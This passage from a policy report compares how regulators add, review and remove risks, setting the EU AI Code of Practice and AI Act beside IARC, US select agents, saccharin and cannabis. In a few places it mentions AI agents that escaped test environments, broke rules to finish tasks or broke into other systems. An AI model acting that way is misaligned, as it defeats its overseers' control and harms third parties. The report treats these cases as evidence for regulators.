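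The Code's drafters needed companies to sign voluntarily, which gave the companies bargaining power. Torchio and Goodger point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (European Policy Centre, 2025) that no EU legislation governs how officials develop a code of practice. This leaves much to the Commission's discretion.

### Who takes part in an IARC verdict

Before IARC officially invites people to a meeting, they must declare their interests, which IARC then assesses. The declaration covers jobs, consulting, research funding for the person or their institution, and non-financial interests such as public statements on the subject (IARC, 2019). IARC publishes relevant conflicts with the list of participants, and anyone who knows of an undisclosed conflict can report it to the head of the programme.

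The declaration helps determine which role a person can have:

- **Working group members** write the review and agree on the grades and the classification. They serve as individual scientists, not as representatives of a government or employer, according to IARC's *List of Participants* (2018).
- **Invited specialists** have knowledge that the group needs but also a conflict of interest. They can join the discussion, but they cannot chair it, draft text about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.
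- **Representatives** of health agencies attend because their agencies are interested in the subject. They do not draft or evaluate.
- **Observers** may come from companies or campaign groups. They do not draft or evaluate either, and they must not try to influence the result.

IARC has a similar policy for its Handbooks, a sister series on cancer prevention. Under its *Guidelines for Observers*, IARC welcomes observers with relevant scientific credentials because they can help ensure that the experts consider all published information and scientific perspectives.

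The people who know a chemical best often work for its manufacturer, so excluding them entirely would lose expertise. The role of invited specialist largely avoids this, because the group can question them about the data without giving them a say in the verdict. It works less well when the dispute is about interpretation. A company toxicologist who thinks that a tumour occurs only in rats can explain why, but cannot write the paragraph that interprets the evidence.

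IARC could also treat different kinds of interest unequally. A scientist who once took €5,000 from a manufacturer has an obvious conflict, but one who has argued for ten years that the chemical causes cancer also has something to lose if the group disagrees. Both must declare their interests, but IARC has to judge how serious each interest is, so it could exclude one scientist and admit the other. Publishing the declarations helps outsiders look for uneven treatment, though it doesn't prevent it.

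The American Chemistry Council complains that IARC generally insists on peer-reviewed studies but refuses to let independent reviewers check its own working groups' conclusions. Such a check could catch mistakes, but choosing the reviewers would restart the argument about conflicts of interest. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) answers critics differently. It notes a growing tendency to dismiss findings that hurt somebody's interests, and calls for IARC to respond with full transparency and to reveal and address every potential conflict. Transparency helps readers spot a biased expert, but it is less help against an honest error that the whole group shares.

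### Access to the Code's drafters

Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the Code's drafts through plenary sessions, workshops and written consultations. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used interviews and lobbying papers to investigate whether those participants had equal influence. They concluded in April 2025 that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", according to Euronews (2025). Torchio and Goodger's summary of the findings says that the companies had dedicated workshops and privileged access to meetings with the Commission.

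Torchio and Goodger also report that experts in the working groups saw the Commission become much less open around the time of the third draft, which removed discrimination from the list. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* similarly argues that a few leading American companies had privileged access during the last stage of drafting. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code.

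In June 2025 the two campaign groups went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*), and that the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). But Torchio and Goodger thought that the Commission had, for the most part, managed the overall process skilfully and inclusively, despite the decline in openness.

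Separate meetings with providers are not improper in themselves. Only a few companies have run these tests on frontier models, and they know which tests would take a week and which would take six months. That knowledge is useful for deciding how to assess a risk, but much less relevant to whether the risk belongs on the list, where a company's main interest is in having fewer duties. The Commission could have limited the workshops to assessment methods and published a note of each one.

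### Did lobbying change the list?

Companies tried to weaken the Code. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that the Code risks creating "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" rules. The March draft then shortened the mandatory list and narrowed the entry for manipulation. Removing discrimination also brought the list closer to existing company practice. *Civil society's urgent warning* points out that Meta and Google had left bias and discrimination out of their own safety frameworks.

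The timing is consistent with lobbying having changed the entries, but also with the drafters' explanation that they had reconsidered the legal definition. Later changes are harder to explain by lobbying. The pressure continued until July, yet the final text restored democratic processes to the manipulation entry and required companies to search five broad types of risk. Loss of control stayed on the list although Hugging Face had asked the drafters to move it. The passages from Meta and the German position paper also criticize the burden of the Code in general, not particular entries.

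Concessions are easier to find among providers' duties. Torchio and Goodger note that the final text dropped whistleblower protection and the "adequacy assessments" that earlier drafts had required of providers. Lobbying may also have led to the deletion of discrimination, but nobody has published evidence that ties that deletion to a particular request.

A log of requests would make such claims testable. For each change to the list, it could record who asked for the change, at which meeting or in which submission, and why the drafters agreed. The EPA came close to this when it published both the comment that led it to widen its definition of PFAS and its reply. The log would also protect drafters from unfair accusations, because they could show that they changed an entry for a reason other than a company's complaint.

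### When a government removes a topic

Elected politicians can also change a list openly. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST quotes the instruction in a notice on the framework's online copy. The instruction covers only this parent framework, but the entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts in NIST's generative AI profile overlap with the three topics.

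NIST has been slow to revise its AI risk framework. In March, slides from NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among future work that would "advance Administration priorities". In July the NIST website still carried the old text, including its category on workforce diversity, and in August the agency still described the revision as in progress. By contrast, NIST started using the term "super intelligence" on its AI programme's page within a day of an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to NIST. But changing a word is easier than revising the framework. The original took 18 months and contributions from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, so a careful revision could reasonably take a long time.

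A new government may legitimately want a different list, even if it accepts the same scientific estimates. A danger is still worth listing when *p*, the chance that it is real, exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), but governments can weigh false alarms (*F*) and prevented harm (*M*) differently. Suppose scientists put *p* at 15 percent. One government sets *F* at 10 and *M* at 90, so its threshold is 10 percent and it lists the danger. Its successor cares more about the burden on companies and less about the harm, so it sets *F* at 30 and *M* at 70. That raises the threshold to 30 percent, and the new government removes the danger from the list.

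The successor would mislead people if it got the same result by having officials change the 15 percent to 5 percent. Deleting the entry without giving a reason would also mislead them, because readers of a technical document usually assume that experts examined an item before removing it. NIST was instructed to remove references, not to reassess the dangers, and has so far been open about this by quoting the instruction. If NIST keeps that notice in the revised framework, companies will know that the topics are missing because of a political decision. Otherwise, they might conclude that NIST had found misinformation to be harmless.

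Another instruction in the same plan supports the view that the disagreement is about values. NIST's slides show that the White House asked for evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and NIST has published work on whether models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek do so. The government evidently thinks that officials can measure slanted output and that at least some of it matters, though it may have good reasons to worry more about a foreign state's propaganda than about false claims in general.

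Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison if the criteria are secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Evidence that companies control

Scientists on an IARC working group read published studies, but much of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it. In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society and two other organisations complained that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the three organisations want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

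The timing of reports makes this dependence worse. Torchio and Goodger note that companies need to give regulators their full reports only when they release a model. Some of the best evidence on loss of control has come from agents that escaped test environments, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers such escapes. If the Act doesn't, regulators may have to rely on what companies choose to tell them about an important listed risk.

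The AI Office also has few people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Torchio and Goodger report that Britain's AI Security Institute has 250 employees, though that figure covers the whole organisation, not one unit.

A regulator with so few staff could save effort by checking companies' statements less closely when they hurt the company. It can usually accept a company's report that its agent broke into somebody else's system as evidence straight away, because the report damages the company's own reputation. A company has an obvious interest in reporting that its model is harmless, so the regulator could require that outsiders be able to check that result before it counts against listing a risk. IARC applies a similar condition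 to unpublished company studies, whatever their results.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can challenge the companies and the AI Office. It has 60 experts who serve renewable two-year terms. They must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers, must publish their declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Each EU country has at least one expert on the panel, and no country has more than three.

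The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all members take part. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and ask for changes. One-third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

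The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to issue an alert, which is sensible because it may not be able to see the company's evidence until the Commission has used its powers. But the Commission set up the system late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models for a year, until its own powers took effect. It appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, ten months into that year (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

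The panel's best-documented work so far is the set of questions its members contributed for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether any incidents had affected the EU. The questions followed a special meeting that the European Commission convened on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to late November, mentions no qualified alert or formal opinion.

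At that November meeting, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", CBRN risks and loss of control. These topics nearly match the list of risks that the Code requires companies to assess. The panel will want to help with those risks, but if it studies little else, the gap in evidence between listed and unlisted risks will soon widen. The Commission has invited members to propose further topics, so they could correct this by choosing mental health or automated AI research.

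### Grading the evidence before choosing the duty

A qualified alert is about one model, and the panel's main tasks do not include deciding whether a type of risk belongs on the Code's list. The Commission could ask the panel to grade the evidence for each current entry and each serious candidate, using predefined grades. The panel would publish the grades along with its estimates of the likelihood and size of each harm. The Commission would then decide whether to impose duties and explain its reasons in writing.

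Companies and campaigners would argue about costs and fairness in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, separately from the panel. The Forum already includes both groups, and in November its members elected one co-chair for commercial views and another for non-commercial ones. Anyone could still send the panel a study, but cost estimates for new duties would go to the Forum and the Commission.

The drafters removed discrimination from the list for a legal reason, without publishing an assessment of the harm. Under a divided procedure, a panel would first have reported how strong the evidence was and whether newer models made the problem worse. The Commission could still have left discrimination off on legal grounds, but people would have known how serious the excluded danger was and could have used the panel's report to argue for changing the law.

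Evidence and values are never completely separate. An expert who insists on very strong studies before calling evidence "sufficient" accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms. IARC reduces this problem by having one group write the rules and another apply them, and the EU could do the same. *F* and *M* also depend partly on facts, such as the number of people who would be hurt, so the Commission should not be free to set them at whatever levels give the answer it wants.

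The division would also take time, and models change every few months. The Commission could impose a temporary duty to test before the panel had finished, as American drug regulators do with a new substance, and the panel could publish its grade later. The Commission would remain free to disagree with the panel, since it has to answer for the duties. But the panel should publish its grades before the Commission decides, because the Commission appoints the panel's members and the AI Office controls their requests for information. Publishing first would make it harder for officials to negotiate an inconvenient grade in private.

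The panel's sixty members can't be expert in every possible harm. The Commission's description of the panel highlights mostly technical fields, such as capability testing, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. The panel is well placed to judge an agent that escapes from a test, but it would probably need psychiatrists and epidemiologists to judge how chatbots affect lonely users. IARC recruits a new working group for each meeting, and the panel could likewise assemble a small group for each risk. Employees of AI companies could serve as invited specialists, explaining their data without helping to grade it. Panel members Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's four entries, could take the same role when those entries are reviewed, answering questions but leaving the grading to colleagues who had no part in writing them.

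## When should items be reviewed, changed or removed?

Experts can grade only the evidence available when they meet, and evidence about AI models goes out of date within months. A regulator can set a date for the next review or wait until new evidence prompts one. Older listing bodies have tried both, and the choice partly determines which entries are reviewed.

### Fixed dates and triggers

The Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the US health and agriculture departments to review the select agent list at least every two years. The list names germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A laboratory that holds one must register with the government, accept inspections and put its staff through an FBI security check. For human diseases, officials consider how badly a germ harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines and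 treatments work.

In December 2024 the two departments removed several agents, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch from animals or raw milk. The disease rarely kills people or passes between them, and it usually responds to antibiotics. The bacteria also live in American wildlife, so strict laboratory security did little to keep them from a determined attacker. Researchers had complained for years that the rules made it very hard to test better vaccines on cattle and bison.

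The departments had proposed removing the same three species in January 2016. A year later they decided to leave the list as it was, and they didn't remove the species until almost nine years after the proposal. Congress had made officials review the entries on time but couldn't make them reach a decision. The EPA's five-year cycle for drinking water has a similar weakness, although that law requires some decisions in each round.

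New evidence can prompt much faster action. In November 2021 the health department added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the department accepted comments afterwards.

A regulator can review entries both in response to events and on scheduled dates. Events are good triggers for additions because a growing danger tends to produce an accident, an experiment or an alarming test result. But no such event prompts anyone to reopen an entry that is no longer needed, so it needs a scheduled review date. The regulator can also write down in advance what evidence would reopen each entry early. For harmful manipulation, news coverage alone would not count, but two good trials might if they showed that newer models are much more persuasive than older ones, or no more persuasive at all.

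### How saccharin came off the list

In 1981 the US National Toxicology Program put saccharin on its list of substances that it reasonably expected to cause cancer in people. Rats that ate large amounts of the sweetener had developed bladder tumours. Regulators had wanted to ban it in 1977, but Congress stopped them and required a warning label.

Over the next two decades, researchers worked out how the tumours arose. Very high doses of sodium saccharin caused crystals containing calcium phosphate to form in the rats' urine. The crystals injured the lining of the bladder, the cells divided rapidly to repair it, and tumours developed. Rat urine is more concentrated than human urine and has a different mix of proteins and minerals, so the crystals don't form in people. Studies of people who used saccharin found no clear increase in bladder cancer.

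The Calorie Control Council, which represents makers of diet foods and drinks, asked the programme to remove saccharin from its list. In 1997 a panel of outside advisers voted four to three to keep it, partly because the human studies couldn't rule out a small risk to heavy users. The programme's scientists favoured removal, and saccharin came off the list in May 2000.

The evidence for removing saccharin from the list was about as strong as such evidence gets. Researchers explained the findings that had put it there, and other laboratories could check each step. They did not have to prove that saccharin was harmless at every dose, which no study could do. An AI regulator could ask for the same kind of explanation. If a risk was listed because a model misbehaved in an experiment, a company might show that the behaviour came from the experiment's artificial instructions and disappeared in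 realistic conditions. A few years without an accident would be much weaker evidence for removal.

The council had an obvious commercial interest, and it turned out to have a good case. But many substances have no trade association willing to pay for years of argument, so a system that relies on petitions will mostly correct mistakes that cost somebody a lot of money.

### Why cannabis waited 57 years

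Governments put cannabis under international control in the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. They placed it in Schedule I, which limits drugs to medical and scientific use, and also in Schedule IV, a smaller group of drugs they considered especially harmful and of little medical value. Heroin is in the same two schedules.

The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence did not carry out a critical review (a full scientific assessment) of cannabis until November 2018. In January 2019 WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV but leaving it in Schedule I. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, in which 53 governments vote on such changes, postponed its decision twice. On 2 December 2020 it accepted the recommendation by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It rejected WHO's other proposals on cannabis, including one to clarify that cannabidiol preparations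 with almost no intoxicating content were outside international control.

By then doctors in many countries were prescribing cannabis-based medicines, so the claim that cannabis had little medical value had been doubtful for years. The treaty set no date for checking that claim. Governments could have asked for a review sooner, but those that wanted strict control had no reason to, and the others could expect a long diplomatic fight.

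Despite the long wait, the vote had a limited effect. Schedule I still applies, and Schedule IV mainly adds a request that governments consider extra restrictions, including a ban. Some governments that voted against the change may have worried more about how the public would interpret it than about the medical evidence. They were entitled to consider public reaction, but a review in the 1980s or 1990s would at least have given them the evidence.

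### Why entries stay

The people who write a list usually move on, and their successors have new dangers to deal with. Nobody has the job of asking whether an old entry still belongs there. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice is much stricter with companies about assigning responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each company must decide who oversees a systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The AI Office could similarly give every entry on the list an owner and give someone else the job of arguing for its removal.

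Officials also have good personal reasons to leave an entry alone. Suppose a regulator has 20 old entries, each with only a 5 percent chance of describing a real danger, and that removing all 20 would do more good than harm. There is still a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of the dangers is real. If that danger causes a disaster, reporters will ask who removed the entry. If the official keeps all 20, companies will pay for unnecessary tests every year, and hardly anyone outside those companies will notice.

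A regulator can make removal less frightening by first moving an entry to a watch tier. Companies would stop full assessments but keep running one common test for, say, two years, and the regulator would restore the entry if the results got worse. The regulator can also let entries lapse unless officials publish a case for keeping them. That works only if officials have time to prepare the case, as the repeated extensions of the American fentanyl order showed.

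An item can also remain regulated as a hazard under other laws after it is delisted. Congress dropped saccharin's warning label in December 2000, a few months after the delisting, but the EPA took another ten years to remove saccharin from its lists of hazardous substances. An AI regulator that delists a risk should therefore notify everyone who has copied the entry into a law, a contract or an insurance policy.

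Caution about removing a risk is sometimes right, because the listing itself may have prevented harm. To distinguish a prevented harm from a false alarm, a reviewer can look at what models do with their safeguards switched off. If a model then gives expert help with a biological weapon, the absence of harm so far suggests that the safeguards are working. If it gives no useful help, the argument for relaxing the duties is stronger, though the next model may be more capable.

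### What has happened to the Code's review

The Code's drafters expected their list to need updating. In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recommended a full review every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between. It also recommended emergency updates to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm or to reduce its effects. After each emergency update, the AI Office would check whether it had been necessary. These updates resemble temporary drug scheduling, except that the drafters had not worked out who would issue them or how, and asked the public for ideas.

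When the final text appeared on 10 July 2025, the chairs asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism with it. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, they wrote that regular reviews would make the rules more predictable for companies and need not be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. They wanted emergency updates to be very rare but to take effect immediately. They also asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with experience of frontier AI research. They wrote that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and think about what they meant.

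The Commission has adopted only part of this.

| What the chairs proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review every two years | The Commission has promised a review at least that often |
| Guidance between reviews | The AI Office may issue guidance |
| Emergency updates | The Commission's published explanations contain no such procedure |
| A foresight unit | No announced unit, but the AI Office prepares surveys of new developments |

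The European Commission promises a review in its *General FAQ* (2025) and gives new technology, changes in the risks and experience with the rules as possible reasons for an update. The Commission repeats the promise in a later set of answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, and adds that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. In *From Code to Compliance*, the think tank interface lists updating mechanisms among the things the AI Office still had to create.

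Article 56 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a fairly weak duty to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes "as appropriate". The Commission declared the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The four entries have not changed since. Uuk reports that the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum an overview in November 2026, and that national governments' representatives received a similar one two days later. Such briefings are close to what the chairs wanted from a foresight unit. But neither commits anyone to changing the list, and staff who also handle enforcement can easily postpone the next one.

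Signatures are a bigger obstacle to quick changes. According to its FAQ, the Commission will share any new text with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign again. A company can also withdraw its signature at any time. An emergency update can hardly take effect immediately if each company must first agree to it, and the companies most affected have the most reason to refuse.

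The chairs could have solved this by having signatories agree in advance to follow an emergency update for, say, six months, though some companies might then have refused to sign. Without such a clause, the Commission can still use its binding powers under the Act against a particular model. Those powers would probably be enough if one company's agent were attacking hospitals. They would work less well if a new danger were discovered in every frontier model, because the Commission would have to deal with the companies one at a time.

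Issuing guidance is quicker than changing the list because nobody has to sign it. The AI Office could explain that "loss of control" includes agents that break rules to finish a routine task, and signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter in light of its guidance. But the AI Office can't use guidance to add a fifth entry, and if it interprets the existing four too broadly, companies will reasonably object that they never agreed to the result.

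The AI Act had also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU, which might have extended a revised list to companies that hadn't signed. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need such approval. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. Revising the Code will take one step fewer, but the revised version will depend even more on companies' willingness to sign.

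### The AI Act's own lists

The Act contains another list, Annex III, with much more detailed rules for revision. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Examples are sorting job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking exams. Unlike the Code's list, Annex III concerns finished systems and their uses, and it binds every company in scope.

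Article 7 allows the Commission to add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how much people depend on its results, whether the harm is reversible, and whether other EU laws already offer protection. Another factor, the system's likely benefit, is not among the Code's criteria.

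To remove a use from the list, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Adding a use requires a higher level of risk than keeping one. Suppose officials could score risks from 0 to 100, the listed uses score about 60, and anything above 10 is significant. A new use would need to score 60 to be added, but a listed use would have to fall to 10 before it could be removed, so a use that scores 30 would stay if it were already listed but could not be added.

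Some gap between the standards for adding and removing a use is helpful, because otherwise a use near the threshold would go on and off the list with every new study. But a very large gap keeps companies working on risks that nobody would list today. Old entries can also lower the standard for new ones, since the Commission compares candidates with the uses already on the list.

Article 112 requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to amend Annex III or the list of banned practices in Article 5. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether the annex needs new areas, which only Parliament and the member states can add. The Commission can change individual uses in the annex by itself, but Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. The European Parliament and Council left Articles 7 and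 112 and the annex unchanged.

The Commission appears not to have used its power to add or remove high-risk uses. That is understandable, because the duties for those uses don't apply yet and there is little experience to learn from. In 2025 it did ask the public whether the annex and the list of banned practices needed changes.

In the July 2026 law, Parliament and the Council added two bans to the list, one on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. They cited the duty to keep the bans under review and the widespread use of such systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the law of the same name, notes that this took the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if its system is meant to produce such material, or if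 the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

The Code's drafters left these harms, among others, off the mandatory list in March 2025, writing that other laws were better suited to some of the risks they had considered. The explicit ban covering intimate images came 16 months later. The drafters may have been right that another law was the better place for the problem, but a regulator that removes or rejects an item for this reason should name the law that will cover it and check that it does. If the law does not yet cover the item, the regulator could keep it on a watch tier until that law is in force.

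### Stability and speed

Companies need time to act on a list. They write safety frameworks, hire testers and sign contracts assuming the entries will stay the same for a while. Each revision makes some of that work useless, but delaying it leaves the list wrong for longer.

Suppose a revision costs companies and officials €20 million. Suppose also that one entry goes out of date every year and does €10 million of damage a year, through needless work or missed dangers, until somebody corrects it. If revisions come every *T* years, they cost €20/*T* million a year. An outdated entry waits *T*/2 years on average to be corrected, so outdated entries do €5*T* million of damage a year.

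yearly cost in € million = 20/*T* + 5*T*

The total is smallest when *T* is 2, at €20 million a year. It rises to €25 million if revisions happen every year or every four years. The best interval would fall to one year if outdated entries did four times as much damage. It would also do so if a revision cost only €5 million, which is a good argument for the streamlined process that the Commission has mentioned.

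Nobody knows the real figures, and the formula leaves out the time that officials need to decide. If the next revision of the Code took nine months, as the first version did, it would take an average of 21 months to list a danger that appeared at a random moment. That delay may be tolerable for a risk that grows slowly, but not for one that could cause billions of euros of damage in a year. This is a reason to have a separate emergency route, even if the regulator rarely uses it.

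Late changes can disadvantage companies that prepare early, as happened with the high-risk rules. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Lawmakers postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline. Companies had known for months that a delay was likely, but those that had spent the most on meeting the original date gained the least from the delay. If this happens often, companies will learn to put off preparing for new rules.

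A regulator can change an entry quickly and still give companies time to comply by announcing the new wording immediately and phasing in the duties. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, run common tests within a few months, and complete a full assessment with their next major model.

### Changing an entry without adding or removing one

Some of the largest changes to a list don't add or remove any entries. In 2012 the American health department narrowed the select agent entry for monkeypox virus to exclude the West African branch, which causes milder disease. When a virus from that branch spread around the world in 2022, laboratories could work with it without meeting the select agent rules once they had identified the branch. In the same revision, the department placed the most dangerous agents already on the list in a new top tier, which gave laboratories that held them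 new duties, including stricter checks on staff.

The July 2026 law changed the AI Act in a similar way. Annex III covers AI systems that serve as "safety components" of water, gas and electricity supplies, among other things. Lawmakers left the text of Annex III unchanged, but they narrowed this entry by redefining "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless a failure would endanger people's health and safety. A program that only helps a waterworks save electricity could now fall outside the entry if its failure would put nobody at risk.

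Lawmakers also moved machinery between two sections of another annex. Machinery stayed on the list, but most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The Code's entries are just as sensitive to wording. For example, when the drafters made automated AI research part of loss of control, companies no longer needed separate risk tiers for it. If the AI Office split loss of control into deliberate resistance by a model and careless rule-breaking by agents, companies would need tiers for both, whereas now they can satisfy the entry by measuring only one. If it instead merged cyber offence with biological and chemical weapons under the name "misuse", the new entry would sound broader than either of the old ones, but a company might meet it with tiers for cyber-attacks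 alone.

Regulators should require the same evidence and consultation for a new definition as for a new entry. Before adopting a new definition, they can test the old and new wordings on a fixed set of cases. For cyber offence, the set might include the Hugging Face break-in, a criminal gang that directs a model step by step, and a model that finds software flaws but can't exploit them. If the new wording no longer covers one of those cases, the regulator can justify the omission or revise the wording before companies rely on it.
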